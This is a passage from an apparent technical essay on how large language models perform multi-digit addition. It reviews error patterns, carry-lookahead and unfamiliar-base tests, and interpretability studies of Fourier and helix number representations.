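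| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 60.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1 | 55.6% |

Misalignments and close-carry errors rarely occur in the same answer. Across all models, 8,081 answers met only the test for misalignment, 9,347 met only the test for close-carry errors, and 543 met both. A close-carry error usually leaves the rest of the answer intact, while a misalignment can make nearly every digit wrong. Claude Opus 4.1 made mostly close-carry errors, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made mostly misalignments. Some models also wrote answers at least 50% longer than the correct one, occasionally thousands of digits long, which Bie and colleagues counted separately.

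The size of the shift depends on how the model splits numbers into tokens. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which use three-digit tokens, most often shifted a number by three places, or one whole token. Gemini and Gemma models, which use a separate token for each digit, most often shifted it by one. GPT-5 also uses three-digit tokens, and it did better when the operands' length was a multiple of three, so that no shorter token was left over at the end. Misalignment errors in GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 varied with operand length in a similar cycle of three. The models with single-digit tokens did not show this pattern, but they made more misalignment errors overall, perhaps because they had three times as many tokens to align.

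The close-carry errors are evidence against the simplest kind of piece table, one that ignores carries. Such a table would make an error wherever a carry was due, whether the column totalled 10 or 19. In random sums, only about a fifth of the columns that produce a carry add up to exactly 10, so only about a fifth of the missed carries would be close ones. But Bie and colleagues found that mistakes next to totals of 9 and 10 were far more common than any other combination. The models usually carry correctly when a total is clearly above or below the limit, but become unreliable when it is close.

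GPT-4 Turbo missed a carry of the same class in 528216453043329 + 470786533633379, where it wrote 998 instead of 999 for the first three digits. The next pair of chunks, 216 and 786, totals 1002, which is barely enough to carry, and their leftmost column totals exactly 10, including the carry into it.

The model could get such a narrow case wrong in two ways. It may estimate the next total only roughly, or it may compute the total of the next digits exactly but fail to determine whether a further carry will reach them. In slightly more than half of the borderline columns in random sums, the two digits total 9, so whether they produce a carry depends on the columns further right. A count of close-carry errors can't distinguish between these two faults.

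### Do the mistakes strike independently?

Suppose a model fails on each close carry with probability p, independently of the others. It then gets a sum with n close carries right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. About one column in five is a close carry, so a ten-digit sum has about two, a 75-digit sum about 15 and a 100-digit sum about 20. With p = 2%, the model gets 0.98² = 96% of the ten-digit sums right, 0.98¹⁵ = 74% of the 75-digit ones and 0.98²⁰ = 67% of the 100-digit ones. Accuracy falls because longer sums contain more close carries, even though the error rate on each one stays the same.

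To check this, Bie and colleagues took the sums with exactly 15 close carries and, for each model, chose the p that matched its error rate. They left out answers that were wrong for other reasons. The chance of getting i close carries right and the next wrong is p(1 − p)ⁱ, which predicts where the first mistake should fall. The observed positions often agreed with this prediction, most closely for Gemma 3 27B. Several models did better than predicted on the last close carry, which fits their generally higher accuracy on the final digits.

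Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, reject a simpler version of the same idea, in which every output token carries the same independent risk of error, so accuracy falls by the same factor with each added digit. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, all with reasoning on, on eight repetitive tasks including addition, and found that this version fits the data badly.

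In their own account, a model follows a sound procedure but pays a little attention to irrelevant tokens at each step, and the resulting errors build up. The model writes a wrong token once the accumulated error crosses a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, r for the noise level and q for the number of directions in which the error can point. The errors in the q directions follow a bell curve whose spread grows in proportion to the number of digits, c, and the answer is right if their squares add up to less than the threshold. With q = 2 the accuracy is

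a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)).

For plain addition, the fitted values for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1 were near r = 0.004 and q = 2. The table below compares the accuracy predicted by these round values with the accuracy predicted by an independent risk of error per digit, chosen so that the two match at ten digits.

| Digits | Accumulating noise | Independent risk of 0.85% per digit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.995% | 96% |
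| 10 | 92% | 92% |
| 20 | 46% | 84% |
| 40 | 14% | 71% |

The accumulating noise barely affects short sums and then causes a steep fall in accuracy. Raju and Netrapalli obtained steep falls even when the prompt spelled out the algorithm, so a steep fall doesn't show that a model lacks one. This weakens a common argument, made by Barman and colleagues, that a model which had learned the rule should get worse gradually, if at all, and that a sudden collapse is a sign it hasn't learned it. Their case is stronger for the small models they examined, whose accuracy collapsed just beyond the longest operands in the training data. Noise wouldn't explain a collapse at that particular length. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the corresponding length for GPT-4.

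The two Google-linked studies conflict less than they seem to. Bie and colleagues find that close carries are roughly independent once they exclude every other kind of mistake. Raju and Netrapalli model all mistakes together, including misalignments, which can happen in more places in a longer number. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on plain addition did not follow the formula at all, but it did when the prompt made the model split the numbers into lists of digits, pair them and carry in a fixed order. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that, without such a prompt, the model uses different methods for numbers of different lengths. If so, it may be a mistake to look for one method behind all of a model's sums.

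### Failed recall, faulty pieces or a noisy algorithm

Failed recall does not explain these mistakes well. Suppose GPT-4 had read 870 billion ten-digit sums, the most its reported training text could hold, and answered a new sum by recalling the nearest one. The nearest stored sum would typically differ from the question by several thousand, so the recalled answer would start correctly and go wrong in about the last four digits. For 20-digit sums, it would go wrong in about the last 14. In most of the mistakes testers found, however, one digit is wrong at the end of a chunk near the front or middle of the answer, and the digits after it are right.

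The misaligned answers are even harder to explain as recall. Their opening digits match the correct sum of a different pair of numbers from the pair in the question. When the operands have 50 digits, this shifted sum is as unlikely to have appeared in the training text as the sum in the question, so the model must have computed even its wrong answer. *Notes on Arithmetic in GPT-4* contains what may be a similar case. On a list of 24 numbers near 812,350, many of GPT-4's totals were about 16.67% too low. That is one sixth, the expected shortfall from adding only 20 of the 24 numbers.

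A faulty procedure that adds numbers chunk by chunk explains much more than memorisation does. If the model used one, its answers would tend to be right inside chunks and wrong where chunks meet. It would struggle when the answer's chunks don't line up with the operands', some of its errors would be shifts of exactly one chunk, and how common a chunk is would matter little. Singh and Strouse found most of this in GPT-3.5, and Bie and colleagues found the shifts in GPT-4o.

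But a general algorithm with noisy steps would produce nearly the same results. School addition in base 1,000 also works on chunks, and someone who knows it well can still write a number in the wrong columns or forget a carry. Teachers do not usually conclude from such slips that a child has memorised a table. If GPT-4 has the right rule for carrying but sometimes fails to apply it, a sum it gets wrong might come out right under a slightly different prompt, whereas if the rule itself is wrong for certain sums, every sum of that kind should fail.

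Heuristics are also a possible explanation. A rule that uses the leading digits to estimate whether the next chunks are large enough to carry would be reliable for most totals but unreliable near the limit, which matches the close-carry errors. Such a rule could also be one part of a piecewise procedure. Since 22.5% of GPT-4o's mistakes fit neither of Bie and colleagues' two tests, the model may use some other method, or several.

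The evidence is also uneven across models. The most detailed analysis of errors at chunk boundaries covers GPT-3.5, and the largest collection of long sums comes from GPT-4o and its contemporaries. For GPT-4, testers have published accuracy figures, the effect of the commas and a modest number of wrong answers. These results are consistent with the same explanation but would not be enough to establish it on their own.

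To distinguish a procedure that looks one chunk ahead for a carry from one that follows carries all the way, the tester has to choose sums on which they give different answers. The two procedures almost always agree on ten-digit numbers, so more random sums of the same kind would not distinguish them quickly.

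## Tests that separate a general rule from a shortcut

A model that adds three-digit chunks and checks only the next pair to the right for a carry fails when that pair totals exactly 999 and itself receives a carry. In 483126615 + 351873826, for example, the pairs total 834, 999 and 1441. The last pair carries 1 into the middle pair, which then reaches 1000 and carries 1 into the first, so the correct answer is 835000441. Because 999 alone produces no carry, the model doesn't add 1 to 834 and writes 834000441, which is a million too small.

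In random sums, this fault affects about one pair of chunks in 2,000. A thirty-digit sum has nine pairs that can receive a carry, so the model gets about 99.5% of random thirty-digit sums right. A tester who tries 100 of them has a 64% chance of seeing no mistakes. But the model fails on every carry chain, a sum in which a carry has to pass through at least one whole pair of chunks. Given thirty 9s plus 1, it writes 24 nines followed by six zeros, when the answer is a 1 followed by thirty zeros.

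An adder can pass a large random test and still have a known weakness. In *Don't Train It, Write It*, Rivadeneira Quintero (2026) had an AI agent write new parameters for addition into two small open models, without training them on sums. Ten sessions produced ten adders, and each got all 3,000 random test sums right, 100 at each length from 1 to 30 digits. But according to the session reports, the adders can fail when five to eight consecutive columns each total 9. A column totals 9 a tenth of the time, so a run of five appears on average only about once in 9,000 such sums. Rivadeneira Quintero therefore describes the adders as exact on the test, but not as proven exact on every input.

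To detect a shortcut, a tester has to choose sums for which the shortcut and the general rule give different answers, or change the task so that the shortcut no longer applies.

### How far ahead models look for a carry

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) chose their sums in this way in *The Lookahead Limitation*. They hypothesised that language models look only one digit ahead. A model about to write the hundreds digit would then use only the total of the tens column to predict whether there is a carry. It would predict no carry if the total is 8 or less, and a carry if the total is 10 or more. If the total is 9, the carry depends on the units column, so the model would have to guess.

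Researchers wrote 100 sums of each of five kinds and gave them to two open models, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. Both models read and write one digit per token.

| Example | Tens column | Is one digit of lookahead enough? | Models' first digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 231 + 124 = 355 | Totals 5, receives no carry | Yes | Usually right |
| 236 + 125 = 361 | Totals 5, receives a carry | Yes | Usually right |
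| 252 + 163 = 415 | Totals 11 | Yes | Usually right |
| 246 + 155 = 401 | Totals 9, receives a carry | No | Often wrong |
| 256 + 142 = 398 | Totals 9, receives no carry | No | Often wrong |

The last row is the most informative. The sum 256 + 142 has no carries, so a model that fails only at carrying should get it right.

Baeumel and colleagues also calculated how often a model that follows this rule should get the first digit of a random sum right. They got 97.4% by treating all 19 possible column totals, from 0 to 18, as equally likely. But 9 is the most common total and occurs in a tenth of random columns, so the figure should be 95%. Gemma scored 97.1% without a solved example in the prompt and 98.0% with one, and Mistral scored 94.6% and 97.5%. Three of these four scores are above 95%, so the rule describes where the models fail more accurately than how often they fail. They apparently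 do somewhat better than a coin toss when the next column totals 9.

Llama-3-8B, which like GPT-4 uses tokens of up to three digits, had the same weakness. In six-digit sums such as 111382 + 111634, a carry from the tens has to pass through a hundreds column that totals 9 before it reaches the thousands digit. Llama-3's accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply on these sums, although it did well when the carry started in the hundreds column. So its lookahead seems to cover only the first digit of the next token.

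All three models are small, and Baeumel and colleagues leave open whether larger ones use digits further ahead. There is some indirect evidence that GPT-4 does. If it checked only one digit past each chunk and guessed whenever that column totalled 9, it would go wrong at about 5% of the places where two chunks meet. Singh and Strouse's sums with commas had two such places each, so GPT-4 would have got about 81 of the 90 right with this method. The March 2023 version got 89, a score the method would reach by luck only about once in a thousand times. It therefore seems to have used more than one digit ahead, at least when commas had grouped the digits from the right.

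GPT-4 Turbo's missed carry in 528216453043329 + 470786533633379 suggests a shorter lookahead. A model that added the whole next pair, 216 and 786, would have found the carry. The columns in that pair total 9, 9 and 12, so checking only the first one or two would not have revealed it. But one wrong answer is weak evidence, and it comes from a different version of the model.

Tests should also vary the carry chains. Strings of 9s are easy to spot, and a model could learn a special rule for them, so one that passes on 999…9 + 1 may still fail on 256 + 144.

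### Base 9 and other unfamiliar bases

Other tests keep the numbers short but change the rules, for example by using base 9. Base 9 uses the digits 0 to 8, and a column carries when it reaches 9 instead of 10, but the column procedure is otherwise the same. In 27 + 35, 7 and 5 make twelve, which is one nine and three units, so one writes 3 and carries 1. The answer is 63, whereas in base ten it would be 62.

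*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on 1,000 additions of two-digit numbers in each of five bases. The paper also tested whether the model could give the number that follows a given number in each base, to check that it understood the instructions.

| GPT-4, % right | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
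| Next number | 98.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 100.0 |
| Sum, no request for steps | 82.3 | 23.4 | 100.0 | 38.4 | 63.0 |
| Sum, asked to think step by step | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| Sum, step by step, after 16 worked examples | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |

Misunderstanding the question can explain only a little of the fall from 100% to 23.4%. GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10 but rarely used. Wu and colleagues see this as an effect like memorisation, since a procedure that worked for any base should not be more accurate in the common ones.

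GPT-4's score of 23.4% probably reflects some real ability in base 9. About 24% of random two-digit sums in base 9 have no carries and so have the same answer as in base ten, so a model could get a similar score on random sums by ignoring the base. But the three other models in the study, all nearly perfect in base ten, scored between 0.2% and 6.6%, so the test must have contained few sums without carries.

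So GPT-4 did not have a procedure that takes the base as an input and works equally well in every base. The result is much weaker evidence about base ten, because a model can have a general algorithm for adding decimal numbers of any length and still fail this test completely. An ordinary pocket calculator would also answer 62, although it has not memorised its sums. The person with Levesque's Book B would make the same mistake, because the book's table contains only totals in base ten.

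Sixteen worked examples raised GPT-4's score in base 9 from 38.6% to 88.4% without changing any of its parameters. Either the model already had most of the ability it needed and the plain instruction did not elicit it, or it could learn the method from the examples. Memorised decimal sums would not have helped with either. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model.

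They also found that GPT-4's accuracy fell more slowly in base ten than in the other bases as the numbers grew. With step-by-step prompts, it got 83.4% of four-digit sums right in base ten and 14.6% in base nine. They interpret the slower fall as a sign of memorisation, because looking up a long sum is no harder than looking up a short one. But we would also expect a slower fall if GPT-4 had learned a procedure and practised it more in base ten, because any procedure with a 5% chance of error in each column loses accuracy more slowly than one with a 40% chance.

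In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) later ran similar tests on eight open models that reason before they answer. They gave each model 32 attempts at each sum, using sums of one to ten digits in bases 7 and 10. In base 10, every model solved every sum at least once. In base 7, the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, got 8% of three-digit sums right on the first attempt but solved 98% within 32 attempts.

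The repeated attempts help to distinguish random errors from a wrong rule. A wrong rule for certain sums would have left those sums unsolved however often the model tried. If instead the model had the same 8% chance on every sum, it would solve about 93% of them at least once in 32 attempts, which is close to what happened. The model was extremely unreliable in base 7, but its failures were not confined to particular sums.

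Even a pass does not prove that a model has an addition procedure that works in every base. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026), which reuses the prompt from Wu and colleagues, includes a model's answer to 66 + 50 in base 7. The model converts the numbers to decimal, adds 48 and 35 to get 83, and converts that back to 146, the correct answer, so it passes using ordinary decimal addition and conversion. GPT-4 could have done the same when Wu and colleagues asked it to think step by step, but it rarely succeeded in base 9 without worked examples.

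### New symbols for the digits

In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) kept base ten but replaced the digits with other symbols, so that 7 might become Y. They used numbers of up to 20 digits and ten different sets of symbols. They argue that a model that has learned the rule should do about as well in the new notation.

| Model | Ordinary digits | New symbols |
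|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.81% | 7.51% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.92% | 16.14% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 96.07% | 5.97% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro (experimental) | 94.88% | 14.21% |
| GPT-4o | 93.39% | 9.59% |

The paper's abstract reports accuracy of 7.5% or less with symbols, which does not match these figures, but the drop is severe either way. Yan and colleagues conclude that the models match patterns and have not learned a rule.

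That conclusion holds only if the new notation adds no difficulty of its own, but the model has to translate every symbol of both numbers, add, and translate the answer back. For two ten-digit numbers with an eleven-digit total, that makes 31 translations. If each has a 5% chance of error, a model that added perfectly would still get only about 20% of the sums right. A failure therefore rules out a method of adding that works equally well in any notation, but it can't show whether the model lacks a rule for ordinary digits or is just bad at translating.

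The results for reasoning models suggest that bad translation is a large part of the explanation. Llama-3.1-8B added the individual positions correctly in the new notation only 0.1% of the time, as judged by another language model. A version trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning did so 39.6% of the time, compared with 45.5% for ordinary digits. This training seems to have removed most of the gap between the notations, and it more likely taught the model to translate carefully than taught it what addition is.

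Models can also fail because they don't treat the prompt as a sum. In *Semantic Deception*, De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025) replaced digits and signs with words, so that "what is the capital of France , answer in one word" stood for 34825 + 6071 =. Each prompt gave the full list of replacements and asked for the calculation. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 always treated the prompt as a sum. The two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, sometimes answered the sentence instead, which is not evidence about how they add.

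### Swapping the operands

Addition gives the same result in either order, so a model that gets a + b right should also get b + a right. Yan and colleagues tested this on 50,000 pairs of numbers, asking open models for each sum ten times in each order. They set the temperature to 0.7, so the answers could vary between attempts.

Under the strictest criterion, a pair counted only if the model was right in one order and wrong in the other on all ten attempts. Llama-3.3-70B had 1,771 such pairs, or 3.5%. The similarly sized Qwen2.5-72B had 25, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B had only 6. When five attempts out of ten were enough, the counts rose to 5,086 for Llama-3.3-70B, 812 for Qwen2.5-72B and 3,232 for Llama-3.1-8B. The small Llama model probably looks better on the strict count because its mistakes varied more between attempts.

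Random errors are very unlikely to have produced the 1,771 pairs, so Llama-3.3-70B must treat the two operands systematically differently. A memorised table of whole sums would have this effect, since a text may contain a sum in only one order. A set of heuristics would too, as would an algorithm that reads the second number less accurately than the first. GPT-4 is also sensitive to order, at least in multiplication, where Ball and colleagues measured a difference of 11 percentage points.

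Recognising that order doesn't matter in addition is weak evidence that a model has learned a general rule for adding. *Unraveling Arithmetic in Large Language Models* (2024) trained models to recognise this property for both the plus sign and an invented operation. With 10,000 to 20,000 training examples, the models reached more than 99% accuracy on new cases, and they did no better with the plus sign than with the invented operation. A model can therefore learn that 47 + 85 equals 85 + 47 without being able to work out either sum.

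### Numbers longer than any in training

The addition method taught in school works for numbers of any length, so another test is to train a model on short sums and then test it on longer ones. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, use length to distinguish models that apply a rule from models that rely on similar cases in their training data. They say that people easily extend the rules of addition to numbers of any length, while language models struggle to.

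In a recent study, Rivadeneira Quintero took Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of the models into which an agent had written adders, and separately trained it in the usual way on 25,600 sums of up to 12 digits. The trained model got 91.5% of sums of up to 12 digits right, 13.0% of those with 13 to 20 digits and none of those with 21 to 30. The adders the agent wrote into the same model scored 100% at all these lengths, although the agent could run the model only on sums of up to 12 digits. The network can therefore hold a procedure that works on sums of up to 30 digits, but ordinary training did not produce one.

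A collapse like this shows that what the model learned depends on length, but not which part of the task failed. For instance, the model may be able to add and carry correctly but never have learned to find the fifteenth digit of a number. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) separates these possibilities in small networks trained on two-digit sums such as 49+07=056. The first test is 049+007=0056, which contains the same numbers in a longer layout. The next tests are true three-digit sums without a carry into the hundreds (241+320=0561), with one (289+173=0462), and with a carry into a new column (782+289=1071). A model that fails the first test has trouble with the layout, so its failures on the others are weak evidence about whether it can carry.

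Yan and colleagues propose a related criterion, that a model with a consistent algorithm should never become more accurate as the numbers get longer. Several of the models they tested did worse on numbers with four to six digits than on numbers with eight to ten. But a rise in accuracy can also come from the way a model splits numbers into tokens, as Bie and colleagues found with GPT-5.

Nobody outside OpenAI can run a strict version of the length test on GPT-4, because it requires knowing the longest sums in the training text. The best substitute is to use numbers so long that people rarely write them down. If GPT-4 adds these poorly, it may have no rule that extends that far, or it may have one and make mistakes in applying it.

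### Does falling accuracy mean that there is no algorithm?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Math is hard*, thinks that falling accuracy on larger numbers is enough to show that a model hasn't learned a general rule. His example is MathGLM, a two-billion-parameter model trained on 50 million arithmetic records. It got 85% of five-digit multiplications right and did steadily worse as the numbers grew. A calculator would score 100% at every length because it runs a multiplication algorithm. Marcus infers that MathGLM never learned such an algorithm and instead generalises by similarity, doing best on problems in or near its training data. If this argument works for multiplication, it should also work for GPT-4's addition, since its accuracy falls with length too.

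The usual reply is that people also make more mistakes on long problems. *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, points out that schools test nine-year-olds on fairly short multiplications. A child who gets all the four-digit ones right passes without having to multiply a six-digit number by an eight-digit one, a task on which OpenAI's o1-mini scored 69.2%. The essay offers no data on people, but most would almost certainly make a mistake in a calculation of that size. Wu and colleagues use terms from linguistics to draw the same distinction between competence, which is what someone knows how to do, and performance, which is what they manage on a given occasion with limited time and attention.

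A model that applies the right rule with a small, constant chance of error per step will become less accurate as the number of steps grows. Bie and colleagues found that carry errors in several large models roughly follow this pattern. A drop in accuracy on longer sums therefore doesn't by itself show that a model lacks a general rule. A calculator is the wrong comparison because its steps practically never fail.

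But if every wrong answer counts as a slip, no result could show that a model lacks the rule. A slip should be irregular, so the model should often get the same sum right on another attempt or with a clearer prompt. A mistake that recurs on every sum of a certain kind is part of the procedure. By this standard, the small model's errors in base 7 look like slips, or at least like unreliable execution, but Llama-3.3-70B's 1,771 lopsided pairs do not.

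Marcus's observation that accuracy was highest close to the training data is a better point than the fall in accuracy itself. Longer problems can't test whether closeness to the training data matters, because they are both less common in training and longer to work through. A test that separates the two effects has to keep the length fixed and vary how familiar the numbers are. The closest check for GPT-4's family is Singh and Strouse's on GPT-3.5, which found that the frequency of a chunk of digits had little or no effect on the errors. That counts against similarity to the training data as the main explanation of those errors, though familiarity clearly matters when GPT-4 adds in base 9 instead of base 8.

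### What a capability test can establish

*Exactness at Inference* (2026) argues that a correct output is not evidence that a model applied a rule. This is nearly right for a single answer. A long series of well-chosen correct answers is better evidence because fewer procedures could have produced them all, although addition is never the only one that could. Kripke raised this problem with "quus", a function that matches addition on every sum a person has done so far but differs from it on others.

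Quus is an artificial example, but limited lookahead produces natural ones. Suppose a model checks only the next three pairs of chunks for a carry. GPT-4's tokeniser splits a ten-digit number into four chunks, so the model never needs to check more than three pairs, and it adds every pair of ten-digit numbers correctly. But it fails when adding 1 to a number made of thirty 9s. A test that used only ten-digit numbers could not distinguish this model from one with a general algorithm, no matter how many sums it included.

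Even a complete set of answers would not show which procedure produced them. A person can add one column at a time from right to left, add in chunks of three digits, or first mark where each carry will occur and then write the answer from left to right. These methods all give the same totals. *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* notes that asking a model to show its working doesn't solve the problem, since the working is more output and may not reflect how the network arrived at the answer.

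A tester can name a shortcut, work out which sums it would get wrong, and try those. Suppose the tester writes 100 ten-digit sums in which one of the two middle pairs totals 999 and receives a carry, and the model gets them all right. A model that checks only one pair ahead would have failed every time, so the test rules out that procedure. The test also limits how many errors a weaker fault of the same kind could cause. By the 5% threshold used for random sums, the model's error rate on sums like these is at most about 3%. About one in a thousand random ten-digit sums is of this kind, so the fault could cause at most about 3 errors per 100,000 random sums. With random sums alone, the tester would need about 100,000 correct answers in a row to reach the same bound.

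No one appears to have published this test for GPT-4. Researchers could still run it on the remaining versions of GPT-4o until OpenAI shuts them down in January 2027.

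## How open models add short numbers in a single step

OpenAI has not released GPT-4's parameters, so outside researchers cannot examine its internal computation as it adds. They have studied other models instead, mostly small ones whose parameters anyone can download. They mainly use sums in which each operand and the answer fit into one token, which is roughly the work GPT-4 has to do for a single pair of chunks. The models answer in one forward pass. Even a small model has room to store every sum of this size, so researchers have to examine its internal computation to tell whether it memorised them.

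### Probes and interventions

These models, like GPT-4, are transformers. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each token in the prompt and passes the lists through a series of layers. In each layer, attention heads copy information from one token's list to another's. Then an MLP (multilayer perceptron), made up of thousands of simple units called neurons, calculates an update from each list and adds it to that list. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a score for every possible next token.

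*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* uses the prompt "226 − 68 =" as its running example. The model, Llama3-8B, receives four tokens (226, −, 68 and =) and has to produce 158. To find out where the answer first appears, the researchers trained probes, small classifiers that try to predict the answer from one token's list of numbers after one layer. On new problems, the probes did well only at the equals sign, and only from about layer 16 of 32 onwards.

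A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the model might not use it. To check whether it does, the researchers ran the model on 21 + 17 =, whose answer is 38, and saved every component's output. Then they ran 226 − 68 = again, replacing one component's output with the saved one. If the correct answer, 158, became less probable and 38 more probable, that component influenced the answer.

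Repeating this over many problems identified a fairly short list of components. A few attention heads copy the operands and the operator to the equals sign, and MLPs in the middle and late layers then raise the score of the right answer. When the researchers replaced the activity of every other component with its average, the model kept 96% of its normal score for the right answer, measured from a baseline in which every component was averaged. They used only problems that the model solves, so the result describes how it reaches correct answers.

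### Rough size and remainder

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, gave GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, extra training on sums of numbers up to 260. The questions were phrased in words, such as "Put together 15 and 93." The model got 99.74% of held-out sums right. Training covered 80% of the pairs, so a lookup table of the training sums would have contained only about 80% of the held-out ones, even counting 15 + 93 and 93 + 15 as the same sum.

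The researchers also converted the final token's list into an answer after every layer, as if the model had stopped there. Between layers 20 and 30 of 48, the answer was rarely exact but often within 10 of the correct sum. If the model were recalling the sum, we would expect it to appear more or less at once at some layer, as a country's capital does when a model recalls it.

The paper examined individual layers as the model computed 15 + 93 = 108. It found that many MLPs raised the scores of all numbers near 108, while other components raised the scores of numbers at regular intervals, such as all the even numbers.

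Fourier analysis breaks a signal into waves, which are patterns that repeat at regular intervals. Here the strongest fast waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. The wave with period 10 peaks at numbers such as 98, 108 and 118, so it identifies the last digit but not the size of the answer. Slow waves, with periods of up to 520, have one broad peak around 108. The sum of the five strongest waves was enough to single out 108.

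To test whether the model relies on these waves, Zhou and colleagues filtered them out of different components:

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 99.7% |
| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Removing the low-frequency components from the MLPs caused errors of 10, 50 or 100 but left the last digit correct. Removing the high-frequency components from attention caused errors smaller than 6. So the model computes the answer's approximate size separately from its remainders, such as the last digit.

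The fast waves came from the model's original training on ordinary text. When the researchers trained the same network on sums from scratch, it developed no fast waves and scored 94.4%, and its wrong answers were often off by one. A smaller version, GPT-2-small, scored only 54% from scratch, but 100% when the researchers gave it the lists that the pre-trained model uses to represent numbers and let it learn everything else anew. Those lists contain knowledge about numbers but no stored sums.

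Zhou and colleagues could see GPT-4's answers but not its internal computation. Every wrong answer differed from the right one by a multiple of 10, which led them to suggest that GPT-4 uses similar waves.

### Adding by turning dials

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe the calculation more fully. They tested three open models on all 10,000 sums of numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. They propose that a model represents a number a as

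h(a) = C · B(a), where
B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)].

Here h(a) is the model's list for the number, and C is a fitted matrix that converts the nine entries of B(a) into the thousands of entries in that list. The first entry, a, places the number on a straight line. Each cosine and sine pair gives a position on a dial. On the dial with period 10, the numbers 6, 16 and 26 all point in the same direction. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase, and Kantamneni and Tegmark also call a line combined with four circles a helix.

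The researchers tested the helix formula by replacing a number's real list with the one the formula predicts. In GPT-J, putting the real list into a run with a different first operand raised the right answer's score by up to 8.34. The helix list raised it by 7.21, and a list from a polynomial curve with equally many terms raised it by 3.09. Deleting the helix from the real list did about as much damage as deleting the whole list.

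According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, GPT-J adds by turning the dials. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of both operands to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn that into an answer. For 36 + 59, the dials would work like this:

| Period of dial | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total | What the total means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
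| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360° = 0° | Multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540° = 180° | Ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 or 195 |

The straight line then distinguishes 95 from 195. Carrying needs no separate step, because the slowest dial moves directly to 95 while the dial with period 10 wraps around. This would help explain why the number of carries in a sum made no clear difference in Singh and Strouse's tests.

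The slowest dial would be enough by itself if the model could read it perfectly, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart. The faster dials keep them apart. Suppose that each dial gives every candidate the cosine of the angle between that candidate and the total, and that all four dials count equally:

| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
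| 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 94 or 96 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 85 or 105 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |

GPT-J's most common mistake is to be off by ten. When it gave a wrong number, the number was ten too small 45.7% of the time and ten too large 27.9% of the time. Sums that needed a carry were no more common among the answers that were ten too small than among the other errors, which is evidence against forgotten carries as the cause. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that GPT-J adds correctly and then misreads the result.

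GPT-4's errors that are multiples of 10 could have the same cause, but missed carries would also produce them. Recall of a similar sum explains them less well, because changing the operands slightly usually changes the last digit. The errors are therefore some evidence against recall for sums this short, even though GPT-4 has ample capacity to store a table of answers.

Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs turn the dials using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, but they could not isolate this calculation in the model. Small networks trained on modular addition sometimes combine circles differently, using what researchers call the "Pizza" algorithm. The helix for the sum fits Llama3.1-8B less well than the other two models, so Llama3.1-8B may use additional methods.

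### Many rough rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* looked at individual neurons and came to a different conclusion. For each of the four basic operations, about 200 neurons per layer in the second half of Llama3-8B were enough to produce the right answers. The researchers plotted when each of these 3,200 neurons responds and matched 91% of them to a simple rule. One neuron responds when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when an operand is even, or when the result has a certain remainder or digit pattern.

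For 226 − 68, the first of these neurons leaves 31 candidates. A rule for results ending in 8 would narrow them down to 158, 168 and 178, and a rule for results from 140 to 160 would leave only 158. Each real neuron adds a little to the scores of the numbers that fit its rule, rather than eliminating the others outright. The right answer usually ends up with the highest score.

Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on problems that fit the rule by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy fell less on problems that did not fit it. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off the 25 neurons per layer that best matched a problem brought accuracy close to zero, both early in training and at the end. The rules developed gradually during training, and the researchers found no earlier mechanism that the rules replaced.

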